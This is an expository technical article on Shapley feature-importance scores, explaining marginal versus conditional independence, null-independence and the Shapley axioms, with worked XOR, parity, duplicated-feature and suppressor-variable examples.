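# Independence and null-independence in Shapley feature importance

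## What a Shapley importance score adds up

A Shapley importance score is one variable's share of the credit for predicting another. Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind the score in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have since replaced the members with variables, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes Shapley values as a default tool for attributing a trained model's output to its inputs. Here, a feature is an input variable, X, and the target is the variable to be predicted or explained, Y.

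A feature can show no link to the target when tested alone and still rank at the top by Shapley score. Both results can be correct, because the test measures only the feature's own link to the target, while the score also includes what the feature adds to every combination of the others. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, simulated 10,000 observations of a target that equals 1 when exactly one of two fair binary features equals 1 (the XOR rule). Four pairwise measures of dependence, including ordinary correlation and distance correlation, were 0 for each feature, but Shapley scores based on distance correlation were 0.265 for each.

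### Two kinds of independence

A feature is marginally independent of the target if knowing only that feature's value does not change the distribution of the target. Suppose two warehouses pack parcels, and the target is whether a parcel arrives late.

| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse B | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

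A parcel is late with probability 0.18/0.60 = 0.30 if it comes from warehouse A and 0.12/0.40 = 0.30 if it comes from warehouse B. Learning only the warehouse should therefore not change the prediction.

A feature is conditionally independent of the target if, once certain other features are known, learning its value doesn't change the distribution of the target. Here the target is whether a train runs late, and the features are whether it rains and whether a passenger carries an umbrella.

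| Rain | Umbrella | Probability of this combination | Chance that the train is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No | No | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The umbrella alone is informative, since the train is late 52% of the time when the passenger carries one and 28% of the time otherwise. But the last column depends only on rain, so the umbrella is conditionally independent of lateness given rain, though not marginally independent of it. XOR produces marginal independence without conditional independence.

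Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, write both conditions in terms of mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Marginal independence is I(X; Y) = 0. Conditional independence requires the mutual information between X and Y to be zero given all the other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package of importance methods, treats marginal versus conditional association as a central distinction among such methods. The distinction also matters outside the Shapley family. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives examples in which a marginally independent feature has a nonzero permutation score.

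### The formula

The Shapley rule needs coalitions and a payoff. A coalition is any subset S of the features, including the empty one, so n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. The payoff is a function v(S) that gives the worth of each coalition, for instance the share of the target's variance explained by the best prediction from those features. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses the word coalition only for non-empty subsets and sets the payoff of the empty one to zero, which leads to the same arithmetic.

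The gain of feature i over a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the payoff with the feature minus the payoff without it. Most of the literature calls this the marginal contribution, where "marginal" means incremental, as in economics. The term "gain" avoids confusion with marginal independence, which is unrelated. The first-in gain is what a feature adds to the empty coalition, and the last-in gain is what it adds after all the others.

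A feature usually has different gains over different coalitions, so a single score has to average them somehow. Shapley's answer is to line the features up in every possible order, let them enter one at a time, and record the gain of feature i at the moment it enters:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

The sum runs over all n! orderings, and P stands for the set of features ahead of i in each one. The second way of writing the score groups together the orderings that have the same features ahead of i:

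φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This sum runs over the coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight on each coalition is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the features in S precede i. Those features can come in |S|! orders and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the weight is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Cho and Joseph (2026) give the two forms together in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*.

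With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two single-feature coalitions, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features. With n features, each coalition size gets a total weight of 1/n. The first-in gain, which is all a one-at-a-time screening test can measure, therefore has a weight of only 1/n in the score.

An additive model is the easiest case to check. Let Y = 3A + 2B + C, where the three features are independent of one another and each has variance 1, and let a coalition's payoff be the variance it explains. A alone explains 3² = 9 units, B explains 4 and C explains 1. Because the features are independent, the payoff of any coalition is the sum of its members' figures.

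| Coalition S | v(S) | v(S) with A added | Gain of A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1/3 |
| B | 4 | 13 | 9 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 5 | 14 | 9 | 1/3 |

A gains 9 wherever it enters, so its score is 9. Likewise, B scores 4 and C scores 1, and the three scores add up to 14, the whole variance of Y. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the general result that, for a linear function of independent features, each feature's score is its squared coefficient times its variance. Here the first-in gain, the last-in gain and the Shapley score are equal. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) points out that, under squared-error loss, these three quantities agree only in very special cases such as this one.

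The weights matter when the gains differ. Rozemberczki and colleagues work through a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone, the pairs are worth 18 (players 1 and 2), 21 (1 and 3) and 23 (2 and 3), and all three together are worth 25. Adding player 1 to the empty coalition, to player 2 alone or to player 3 alone gains 7, but adding it to players 2 and 3 together gains only 2. The weighted sum is 7/3 + 7/6 + 7/6 + 2/3 = 32/6, or about 5.3. Player 1's gains in the six orderings are 7, 7, 7, 2, 7 and 2, which also average 32/6.

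### The four axioms

Shapley listed properties that a fair division should have and proved that the averaging rule is the only one that has them all. Rozemberczki and colleagues use a version with four properties.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the payoff of the full set of features minus the payoff of the empty coalition. The scores of 9, 4 and 1 above add up to 14, as required.

Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that have the same gain over every coalition containing neither of them. Owen and Prieur consider the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂ in a population where x₁ always equals 10⁶x₂. The two features have equal scores, even though the first has by far the larger coefficient and the larger variance, because each determines the other and so adding either one to a coalition that contains neither gives the same gain.

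Linearity means that if one payoff is the sum of two others, each player's score for that payoff is the sum of the player's scores for the other two. The last axiom requires a score of zero for any null player, a player whose gain is zero for every coalition.

The null-player axiom is the easiest of the axioms to read too much into. It implies that a feature with no gain over any coalition scores zero, but it does not imply the converse, so Raskutti and colleagues call it "uni-directional". Its condition is also about the payoff, not independence from the target. When the payoff is explained variance, a marginally independent feature has no first-in gain, but the axiom requires zero gain over all the other coalitions as well, and in the XOR case each feature has a gain over the other. Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, call a feature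 that meets the full condition null-independent, which is a stricter requirement than marginal independence.

Conditional independence from the target given all the other features does not guarantee a score of zero either. In the train example, the umbrella alone explains 6% of the variance in lateness and adds nothing to a coalition that contains rain. With two features, each gain has weight 1/2, so the umbrella scores 3%. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero if it is independent of the target given every possible coalition of the other features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) state the same condition for their method in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, with the model's prediction in place of the target.

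### What the payoff can measure

The formula works with any v, so two analysts can apply it correctly to the same data and get largely unrelated scores. In the XOR simulation of Fryer and colleagues, each feature scored 3.19 under one method, 0.265 under the distance correlation and 0.16 under a third measure of dependence. Pries and colleagues cite the first two scores as a sign of how hard importance scores are to interpret, and ask which method is correct. But the scores are amounts of different things, so a reader has to know what payoff a score divides before interpreting it.

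Some payoffs concern a single prediction and others a whole population. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations, which account for an individual prediction such as one patient's diagnosis, from global ones, which account for a model's behaviour across a dataset. Payoffs also differ in whether they describe the data or a model. Fryer and colleagues compute theirs directly from the dependence between the target and the features in S, without a model. Pries and colleagues similarly measure how far, on average, knowing the features in S shifts the distribution of the target, as a fraction of the largest possible shift. Most other payoffs rely on a trained model, or on models that the analyst refits for each coalition, and the resulting scores describe what those models have learned.

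Three families come up again and again.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a local score for a single model prediction. The payoff of a set of features S is the model's expected output given the values of those features in that case, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its coefficient times its deviation from its mean. For example, if such a model predicts 3A + 2B + C and all means are zero, a case with A = 1, B = −1 and C = 0 has SHAP scores of 3, −2 and 0. Local scores can therefore be negative, and C scores zero in this case even though it accounts for part of the variance in the population. Averaging the local scores over the population would give zero for all three features,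 which is why global summaries of SHAP usually average the absolute values.

SAGE, from the paper by Covert and colleagues on additive importance measures, is a global score based on a model's loss, meaning its average prediction error on whatever scale the analyst chooses. The payoff is how much the loss falls when the model can use the features in S instead of giving every case the mean prediction. By linearity, a SAGE score equals the average of SHAP-style scores for the loss on individual cases. If the model is the best possible and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the payoff is the mutual information between the target and the features in S.

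Shapley effects are global, and their payoff is explained variance, as in the additive example. They came from sensitivity analysis, where an engineer knows a function and wants to find which uncertain inputs drive its output, but the same calculation applies to a target in observed data. A version for regression, dating from 1980, averages the improvement in R² when a variable enters the model over all possible orders of entry. Adding a feature never reduces the variance that the best prediction explains, so every gain, and therefore every Shapley effect, is at least zero.

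| Family | Payoff of a coalition S | Scope | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Expected model output for one case, given its values in S | Local | A model's prediction |
| SAGE | Fall in the model's expected loss when it can use S | Global | A model's performance |
| Shapley effects | Variance that the features in S explain | Global | The target, or the output of a known function |

To compute SHAP or SAGE, the analyst has to decide what values to feed the model for the features outside the coalition S, because a trained model needs a value for every input. One option is to draw them from their distribution given the features in S, which respects the dependence among features. A feature that the model never uses can then earn a nonzero score, because it carries information about features that the model does use. The other option is to draw them from their overall distribution, ignoring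 the values of the features in S. Covert and colleagues define SAGE using the first option but compute it using the second because that is easier. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect the information in each feature less and the mechanics of the model more. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* holds that the two options estimate different quantities and that neither is always better. Software often makes this choice by default, so it is worth checking which option it uses.

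Every score so far could be either a population score, which follows from the true distribution of features and target, or a fitted score, which comes from a trained model or a finite sample. In practice people nearly always have a fitted score and want to draw conclusions about the population score. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the difference between the two into model error and estimation error. Model error is the difference between the population score and the score that the fitted models would produce with unlimited evaluation data. A linear model that cannot represent a nonlinear relationship has model error, and so does a flexible model with too little training data. Estimation error comes from evaluating the models on a limited sample and from numerical shortcuts in the averaging. Under squared-error loss, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its SAGE scores approach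 the unscaled Shapley effects of the target, so the scores then describe the data and not only the model. This is not guaranteed for a model that has missed an interaction.

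## Working out the XOR example by hand

Let X1 and X2 be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The target Y = X1 XOR X2 equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A staircase light with a switch on each floor works the same way. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but someone who sees only one switch can't tell whether the light is on.

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
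|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the two rows with X1 = 0, Y is 0 once and 1 once, so the chance that Y = 1 is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. The chance is also 1/2 in the rows with X1 = 1, and in the rows for either value of X2. This matches the overall chance that Y = 1, so each bit is marginally independent of Y, which is a stronger property than being uncorrelated with it, even though the two bits together determine Y.

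Here, a coalition's payoff is the share of the target's variance that it explains. With one bit, the best prediction of Y is 1/2, the same as with no features.

| Coalition | Best prediction of Y | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | Y itself | 1 |

Two features can enter in two orders.

| Ordering | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 0 | 1 |
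| X2, then X1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first bit to enter adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each scores 1/2 when averaged over the two orderings. Symmetry and efficiency give the same answer without orderings, since symmetry makes the two scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1. An efficient rule therefore cannot give both bits zero on the grounds that each is independent of the target.

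Features have synergy when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate worths. XOR is an extreme case because both separate worths are zero.

### The score under other payoffs

When the bits are fair, they are symmetric under any payoff that treats them alike, so each gets half of the pair's value. The size and unit of that half depend on the payoff.

| Payoff | One bit | Both bits | Score per bit |
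|---|---|---|---|
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bit |
| Explained variance, unscaled | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Gain in accuracy of the best guess | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Distance correlation | 0 | 0.53 | 0.265 |

Pries and colleagues use the Berkelmans-Pries dependency as the payoff. It measures a shift in the target's distribution by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities. Knowing both bits moves the probabilities of Y from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1, so the changes add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in every row of the XOR table. The dependency divides this total by the largest possible shift, which comes from knowing Y itself. That shift is also 1, so the dependency is 1/1 = 1.

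Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has one bit of uncertainty and a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. Knowing both inputs removes that uncertainty. A guess at Y without any inputs is right half the time, and knowing one input doesn't improve it. A guess based on both inputs is always right, so the pair adds 0.5 to accuracy.

The distance correlation between the pair of bits and the target is only 0.53, although the two bits completely determine the target. *Model independent feature attributions*, the published version of the paper by Fryer and colleagues, explains that this measure reaches 1 only if the target is a linear function of the features, which XOR is not. A score of 0.265 should therefore be compared with a total of 0.53, not 1.

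Pries and colleagues ran 468 importance methods, including their own, on XOR data with and without an unrelated third feature, and checked whether each bit scored within 0.01 of 0.5. Only 13 methods passed. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the methods, because a correct Shapley score measured in unscaled variance is 0.125 and would fail too.

Local scores need a separate calculation, one case at a time. The model here is the XOR function itself. Its expected output is 0.5 when at most one bit is known, and 1 or 0 when both are known. The first bit to enter therefore contributes nothing, and the second contributes +0.5 if Y = 1 or −0.5 if Y = 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each bit a local score of +0.25 if Y = 1 or −0.25 if Y = 0.

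| X1 | X2 | Output | Local score of X1 | Local score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each bit's Shapley values average 0 over the four equally likely cases, and their average size is 0.25. The sign depends on the output, so X1 = 1 has a positive value when X2 = 0 and a negative value when X2 = 1. Because the bits are independent, the missing bit's conditional and overall distributions are the same, and the analyst can draw from either without changing the results.

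Fryer and colleagues report a SHAP score of 3.19 per bit, which can't be on this scale because no gain can exceed 1 when the output lies between 0 and 1. They trained a classifier with XGBoost, a tree-based learner, and SHAP software usually explains such classifiers in log-odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, which probably explains the larger number.

### Adding features

X1 and X2 still each get half the payoff when a dataset has more features, if the added features are unrelated to the problem. Suppose Z is independent of X1 and X2 taken together, and so of Y. Adding Z to any coalition doesn't change its payoff, so X1 adds the full payoff when X2 comes before it in the ordering and nothing otherwise. For every ordering with X2 before X1, there is another with the two swapped, so X2 comes before X1 in exactly half of the orderings, however many unrelated features there are.

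With three features, X1 gains 1 over the coalition of X2 alone, with weight 1/6, and 1 over the coalition of X2 and Z, with weight 1/3, for a total of 1/2. With 100 features, 98 of them unrelated, X1's gain over the empty coalition has a weight of only 1/100, but half of the total weight still falls on coalitions that contain X2.

XOR is the k = 2 case of k-bit parity, where Y is 1 when an odd number of k independent fair bits equal 1. If we fix any k − 1 of the bits, Y equals the remaining bit when the fixed bits contain an even number of ones, and its opposite otherwise. The remaining bit is fair, so Y is still 50/50. Any set of k − 1 or fewer bits is therefore uninformative about Y.

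Only the coalition of all k bits has a positive payoff, so a bit adds to the payoff only when it enters last. This happens in (k − 1)! of the k! orderings, which gives each bit 1/k of the payoff. With five bits, 31 of the 32 coalitions are worth nothing and each bit scores 0.2. An analyst who tested every set of four or fewer bits would find no association with the output.

Owen and Prieur give a rule that covers both parity and milder interactions. When the features are independent, a function's variance splits into one component for each feature and one for each set of interacting features. A feature's Shapley effect is its own component plus 1/k of each k-way interaction component it takes part in. Cho and Joseph also describe this 1/k split. The parity of k features has all its variance in one k-way component.

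Interactions can also make a feature that is marginally independent of the target score higher than one that is clearly associated with it. Let A, B and C be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = A + 2BC. The product BC is +1 when B and C agree and −1 otherwise, so it is XOR in another coding. The A term has variance 1, and the interaction of B and C has variance 2² = 4. The scores are 1 for A and 2 each for B and C. A ranks last even though it is the only feature that correlates with the target (correlation about 0.45).

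### Copies of the partner

A dataset can contain the same information twice, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Suppose there are n − 1 identical copies of X2, which with X1 makes n features. Any one copy completes the pair with X1, so X1 gains the full payoff unless it enters first, which happens in 1/n of the orderings. Its share is therefore 1 − 1/n of the payoff.

A copy adds something only if X1 is already in the coalition and no other copy is. The ordering must then start with X1 followed by that copy. This has probability 1/n × 1/(n − 1), so the n − 1 copies together get the remaining 1/n.

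| Number of features n | Share of X1 | Share of each copy of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 1/90 |

Pries and colleagues list the case n = 3, where X1 scores 0.667 and each of the two copies scores 0.167. X1 and X2 have the same role in the formula for Y, and each is marginally independent of Y, but X1 scores four times as much because only X2 has a substitute. The copies need not be literal, since Owen and Prieur prove that a feature's score stays the same under any invertible recoding. If the analyst treats all the copies as one player, the scores return to 1/2 and 1/2.

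A marginally independent feature i can't have a Shapley value above 1 − 1/n under a monotone payoff, meaning one that never falls when a feature is added. Beyond monotonicity, the proof assumes only that the empty coalition and i alone are both worth nothing. N denotes the set of all n features.

1. In 1/n of the orderings, i enters first. Its gain there is v({i}) − v(∅) = 0.
2. In every other ordering, its gain is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), where P is the set of features ahead of it. Because the payoff is monotone, v(P ∪ {i}) is at most v(N) and v(P) is at least 0. The gain is therefore at most v(N).
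3. The average over all orderings is at most (1/n) × 0 + (1 − 1/n) × v(N).

With the copies, X1 reaches this limit because it gains the whole payoff whenever it is not first. For two features the limit is 1/2, so each bit in the plain XOR has the largest share a marginally independent feature can have.

Explained variance, mutual information and the Berkelmans-Pries dependency are all monotone. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, point out that the accuracy of the best possible classifier is too. A trained classifier, however, can lose accuracy when features are added. Kohavi and John ran the decision-tree program C4.5 on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3% with all six but 11.1% with only the relevant three. Fryer and colleagues warn that their dependence measures, including distance correlation,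 can also fall as a coalition grows, so the proof doesn't cover those scores.

### When the bits are not quite fair

Exact marginal independence is fragile because each feature is independent of Y only when the other feature is fair. Suppose X1 is fair but X2 equals 1 with probability q. Given X2, Y is either X1 or its opposite, and both are fair, so X2 is independent of Y for any q. When X1 is 0, Y equals X2 and is 1 with probability q. When X1 is 1, Y is 1 with probability 1 − q. X1 is therefore independent of Y only at q = 0.5.

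Y is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The best prediction from X1 is q or 1 − q, each half the time. Both values are |1 − 2q|/2 from the mean, so X1 alone explains a variance of (1 − 2q)²/4, which is a share of (1 − 2q)² of Y's variance.

Owen and Prieur have a formula for any two features that together determine the target. If a and b are the shares of variance that the two features explain alone, the first feature's score is the average of its first-in gain a and its last-in gain 1 − b, or (1 + a − b)/2. With a = (1 − 2q)² and b = 0, the shares are

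X1: (1 + (1 − 2q)²)/2

X2: (1 − (1 − 2q)²)/2

| q | Share X1 explains alone | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The scores change smoothly with q, but with enough data, the result of an independence test on X1 would change as soon as q moved away from 0.5. At q = 0.4, such a test would detect that X1 depends on the target but would find no dependence for X2, yet their scores differ by only 0.04. At q = 0.1, X2 is nearly always 0, so Y nearly always equals X1, which leaves less for X2 to explain.

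If both bits are biased, neither is exactly independent of the target. For example, if each equals 1 with probability 0.4, each alone explains just under 4% of the target's variance, but by symmetry each still scores half. The high score therefore does not depend on exact independence. A feature weakly associated with the target can also get nearly all of its score from its interaction with another feature, and weak associations are much more common in real data than exact zeros.

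Once the two bits have different distributions, the shares depend on the payoff. At q = 0.1, X1 alone removes 0.53 bits of the target's one bit of uncertainty and has a Berkelmans-Pries dependency of 0.8. The same averaging then gives X2, which is independent of the target, a share of 0.23 under mutual information, 0.10 under the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, and 0.18 under explained variance.

### A high score without an interaction

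In the XOR example, each feature is marginally independent of the target and receives importance only through the interaction. The same holds for any marginally independent feature when the features are independent of each other, because it has no variance component of its own and can only receive shares of interactions. If the features depend on each other, such a feature can receive importance even when the relationship is purely additive.

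Suppose one microphone records a voice plus background hum, and a second records only the hum. The voice z and the hum d are independent standard normal variables. The target is Y = z, and the features are X1 = z + d and X2 = d. X2 is independent of Y because the hum is independent of the voice. But subtracting the second recording from the first gives Y = X1 − X2 exactly. This formula has no product of features, and a change in X2 has the same effect whatever the value of X1.

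X1 has variance 2 and covariance 1 with the target Y, so the best prediction of Y from X1 is X1/2, which has variance 2/4 = 1/2. Y has variance 1, so X1 alone explains half of Y's variance.

| Ordering | Gain of X1 | Gain of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X2, then X1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 1/4 |

X2 gets a quarter of the explained variance because it removes noise from X1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. X2's share grows with the noise. If the hum has variance s², the share is s²/(2(1 + s²)), which is 0.45 when s² = 9 and approaches the two-feature limit of 1/2 as s² increases.

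Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) give a similar example for classification in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. Two classes form elongated diagonal clouds of the same shape, and their centres differ along one axis only. The feature on the other axis can't separate the classes alone, but the two features together separate them better than the informative one does by itself.

The result depends on how the analyst computes the payoff. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) show this in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* for a target that is either −1 or +1. They compare two ways of dividing R², the share of variance that a linear model explains. The suppressor's score is nonzero if the analyst refits the model for each coalition, but exactly zero if the analyst fits only the full model and credits each feature with its weight times its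 correlation with the target.

For the two microphones, the shortcut multiplies standardised weight by correlation, which gives X1 a share of √2 × 1/√2 = 1 and X2 a share of −1 × 0 = 0, instead of 3/4 and 1/4. It gets these shares by valuing X1 alone at 1, although a model with only X1 can explain just half of the variance. Wilming and colleagues still favour giving X2 a share of 0, because they hold that an important feature must be statistically associated with the target. A true share of explained variance can never be negative, but their refitted score for the suppressor is, because they rescale the model's weights to unit length.

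Unlike in the XOR case, local scores here also depend on how the analyst fills in missing features. Take the model X1 − X2 and a case with X1 = 2 and X2 = 0, where 0 is the hum's average level. If the analyst draws missing values from their overall distribution, X1 scores 2 and X2 scores 0. If the analyst draws them from their distribution given the known features, X1 alone gives a prediction of 1, because half of a loud recording is usually hum. Adding X2 = 0 shows that this recording is all voice and raises the prediction to 2, so X1 scores 1.5 and X2 scores 0.5.

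### Where the example comes from

The XOR example is older than Shapley importance scores in machine learning. It comes from feature selection, which means choosing which inputs to give a learning program. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, cite a parity example that Kira and Rendell used in 1992 to test the selection algorithm Relief. They also observe that defining relevance one feature at a time fails on parity.

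The "Correlated XOR" problem, which Kohavi and John used again in 1997, was designed to show that other definitions also go wrong. It has five binary features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, X5 is always the opposite of X3, and the target is X1 XOR X2. The eight possible cases are equally likely.

| A feature is relevant if... | Relevant features in Correlated XOR |
|---|---|
| it appears in every logical formula for the target | X1 |
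| its value changes the distribution of the target | None |
| its value changes the joint distribution of the target and the other features | All five |
| its value changes the distribution of the target once all the other features are known | X1 |

None of these answers is satisfactory, because X3 and X5 are unrelated to the target, while a predictor needs X1 and just one of X2 and X4. Kohavi and John therefore distinguish two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some subset of the other features improves the best possible classifier. X1 is strongly relevant, X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

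The Shapley scores follow from the rules for copies and unrelated features. X4 is a recoded copy of X2, so the shares are 2/3 for X1, 1/6 each for X2 and X4, and 0 for X3 and X5. In this example, features with a higher degree of relevance have higher scores, but that isn't true in general. If Y = 10A + B, with A and B independent and of variance 1, and the dataset contains A twice, the two weakly relevant copies of A score 50 each, while the strongly relevant B scores 1.

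John and colleagues also tested parity by training the decision-tree program ID3 on 100 cases with ten bits each. The parity of five bits determined the target, and the other five bits were random. ID3's error rate on all 1,024 possible cases was 50%, no better than guessing. Backward elimination, which starts with all the features and drops them one at a time, reduced the error to 0%. Starting from the full set helps because each relevant bit has a last-in gain there, whereas a search from the empty set has no first-in gain to guide it.

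Guyon and Elisseeff used XOR to warn against discarding features that look useless alone before fitting a more elaborate model. This shortcut was tempting because, by 2003, researchers were choosing among thousands of features, often genes. In their example, four clouds of points sit at the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same class. The two classes overlap completely along either axis, but they are easy to tell apart in the plane, though not with a straight line. They also mention extending the example to parity with more bits and to a chessboard whose squares alternate between the classes.

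Fryer and colleagues applied the example to Shapley scores in 2020 and checked that the two bits scored the same, but they did not propose what the score should be. Pries and colleagues argued in 2023 that each bit should score exactly 1/2, since the bits have the same role and together determine the target.

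## What a score of zero does and does not say

Readers usually want to conclude from a score of zero that the feature adds nothing to any coalition. This is the converse of the null-player axiom, and it holds for some payoffs but not others. Where it holds, a zero shows only that the feature adds nothing to what that payoff measures.

Pries and colleagues prove the converse for their own payoff, the Berkelmans-Pries dependency. Under this payoff, feature i is null-independent if

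Dep(Y | S ∪ {i}) = Dep(Y | S)

for every coalition S that leaves out i. Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, start from the average change that knowing X makes to the probabilities of Y:

UD(X, Y) = Σ p(x) × Σ |p(y | x) − p(y)|

The outer sum runs over the values of X and the inner sum over the values of Y. Learning that Y = y raises the probability of y by 1 − p(y) and lowers the other probabilities by the same total, so for a discrete target the largest average change is UD(Y, Y) = 2(1 − Σ p(y)²). The dependency is the ratio of the two:

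Dep(Y | X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y)

It lies between 0 and 1, and it has no value for a constant target, because the denominator is then 0.

In the train example, knowing about the umbrella changes the chance of lateness from 40% to either 52% or 28%. Either way, the chances of lateness and punctuality each change by 0.12, for a total of 0.24. The largest possible change is 2(1 − 0.4² − 0.6²) = 0.96, so the dependency on the umbrella is 0.24/0.96 = 0.25. The umbrella adds nothing once rain is known, so its score is 0.25/2 = 0.125.

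### Why zero implies null-independence for this payoff

The proof needs the dependency to be monotone, and that follows from a fact about averages.

1. Take a coalition S with values s. The probability p(y | s) is the average of p(y | s, x) over the values x that feature i can take in that situation. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, so |p(y | s) − p(y)| is at most the average of |p(y | s, x) − p(y)|.
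2. Summing over y and averaging over s gives Dep(Y | S) ≤ Dep(Y | S ∪ {i}). No gain is negative.
3. The score is a weighted sum of the gains, and every weight is positive. A sum of terms that are all at least zero can equal zero only if each term does. A feature with a score of zero is therefore null-independent.
4. In the other direction, a null-independent feature has no gains to add up, so it scores zero.

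Only step 3 uses monotonicity. Without it, positive and negative gains could cancel.

Null-independence also implies marginal independence. The first-in gain is Dep(Y | Xi) and has weight 1/n, and the other gains can't be negative, so the score is at least Dep(Y | Xi)/n. If the score is zero, Dep(Y | Xi) must be zero too. This happens only when all the absolute differences it sums are zero, so Xi and Y are independent. The reverse implication fails for XOR, where each bit is independent of Y but scores 1/2.

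The result doesn't carry over to importance scores in general. Pries and colleagues checked both directions for their 468 methods on small synthetic datasets, counting anything within 0.01 of zero as zero. Of these methods, 283 gave zero to the null-independent features, but only 97 gave every other feature a nonzero score. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because a method that tests one feature at a time has to give each XOR bit a zero.

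A zero also depends on which features are in the dataset. If X1 is the only feature, it is null-independent of Y = X1 XOR X2 and scores 0. Adding X2 to the dataset raises X1's score to 1/2. The score also depends on how a feature is coded. Suppose X is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the target is whether X is odd. If X is the only feature, it scores 1 because it determines the target. If an analyst groups the values into 1–2 and 3–4, each group is half odd and half even, so the grouped feature scores 0.

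### Exactly zero and nearly zero

Under a monotone payoff, removing all the features that score exactly zero does not reduce the payoff. Each is a null player, so it adds nothing to the payoff whichever other features are present. Removing all the features with a last-in gain of zero, however, can reduce the payoff. For example, two copies of the same informative feature each have a last-in gain of zero, but removing both loses their information.

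Features that score almost zero can be essential as a group. For example, a model might predict the parity of ten independent fair bits from 20 features, made up of the first nine bits and 11 copies of the tenth. Adding a copy of the tenth bit improves the prediction only when the other nine bits are already present and no other copy is. Only one coalition of nine features meets that condition, and its weight is 9! × 10!/20!, or 1/1,847,560. Each copy therefore scores about 0.0000005 when the full payoff is 1. If an analyst dropped all 11 copies because of their tiny scores, the model could predict the parity no better than chance.

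A very small score doesn't rule out a strong marginal link either. The lower bound above implies that the target's dependency on a feature alone is at most n times that feature's score. With 100 features, one that scores 0.01 may still determine the target by itself. For example, if all 100 are copies of a feature that determines the target, each scores exactly 0.01.

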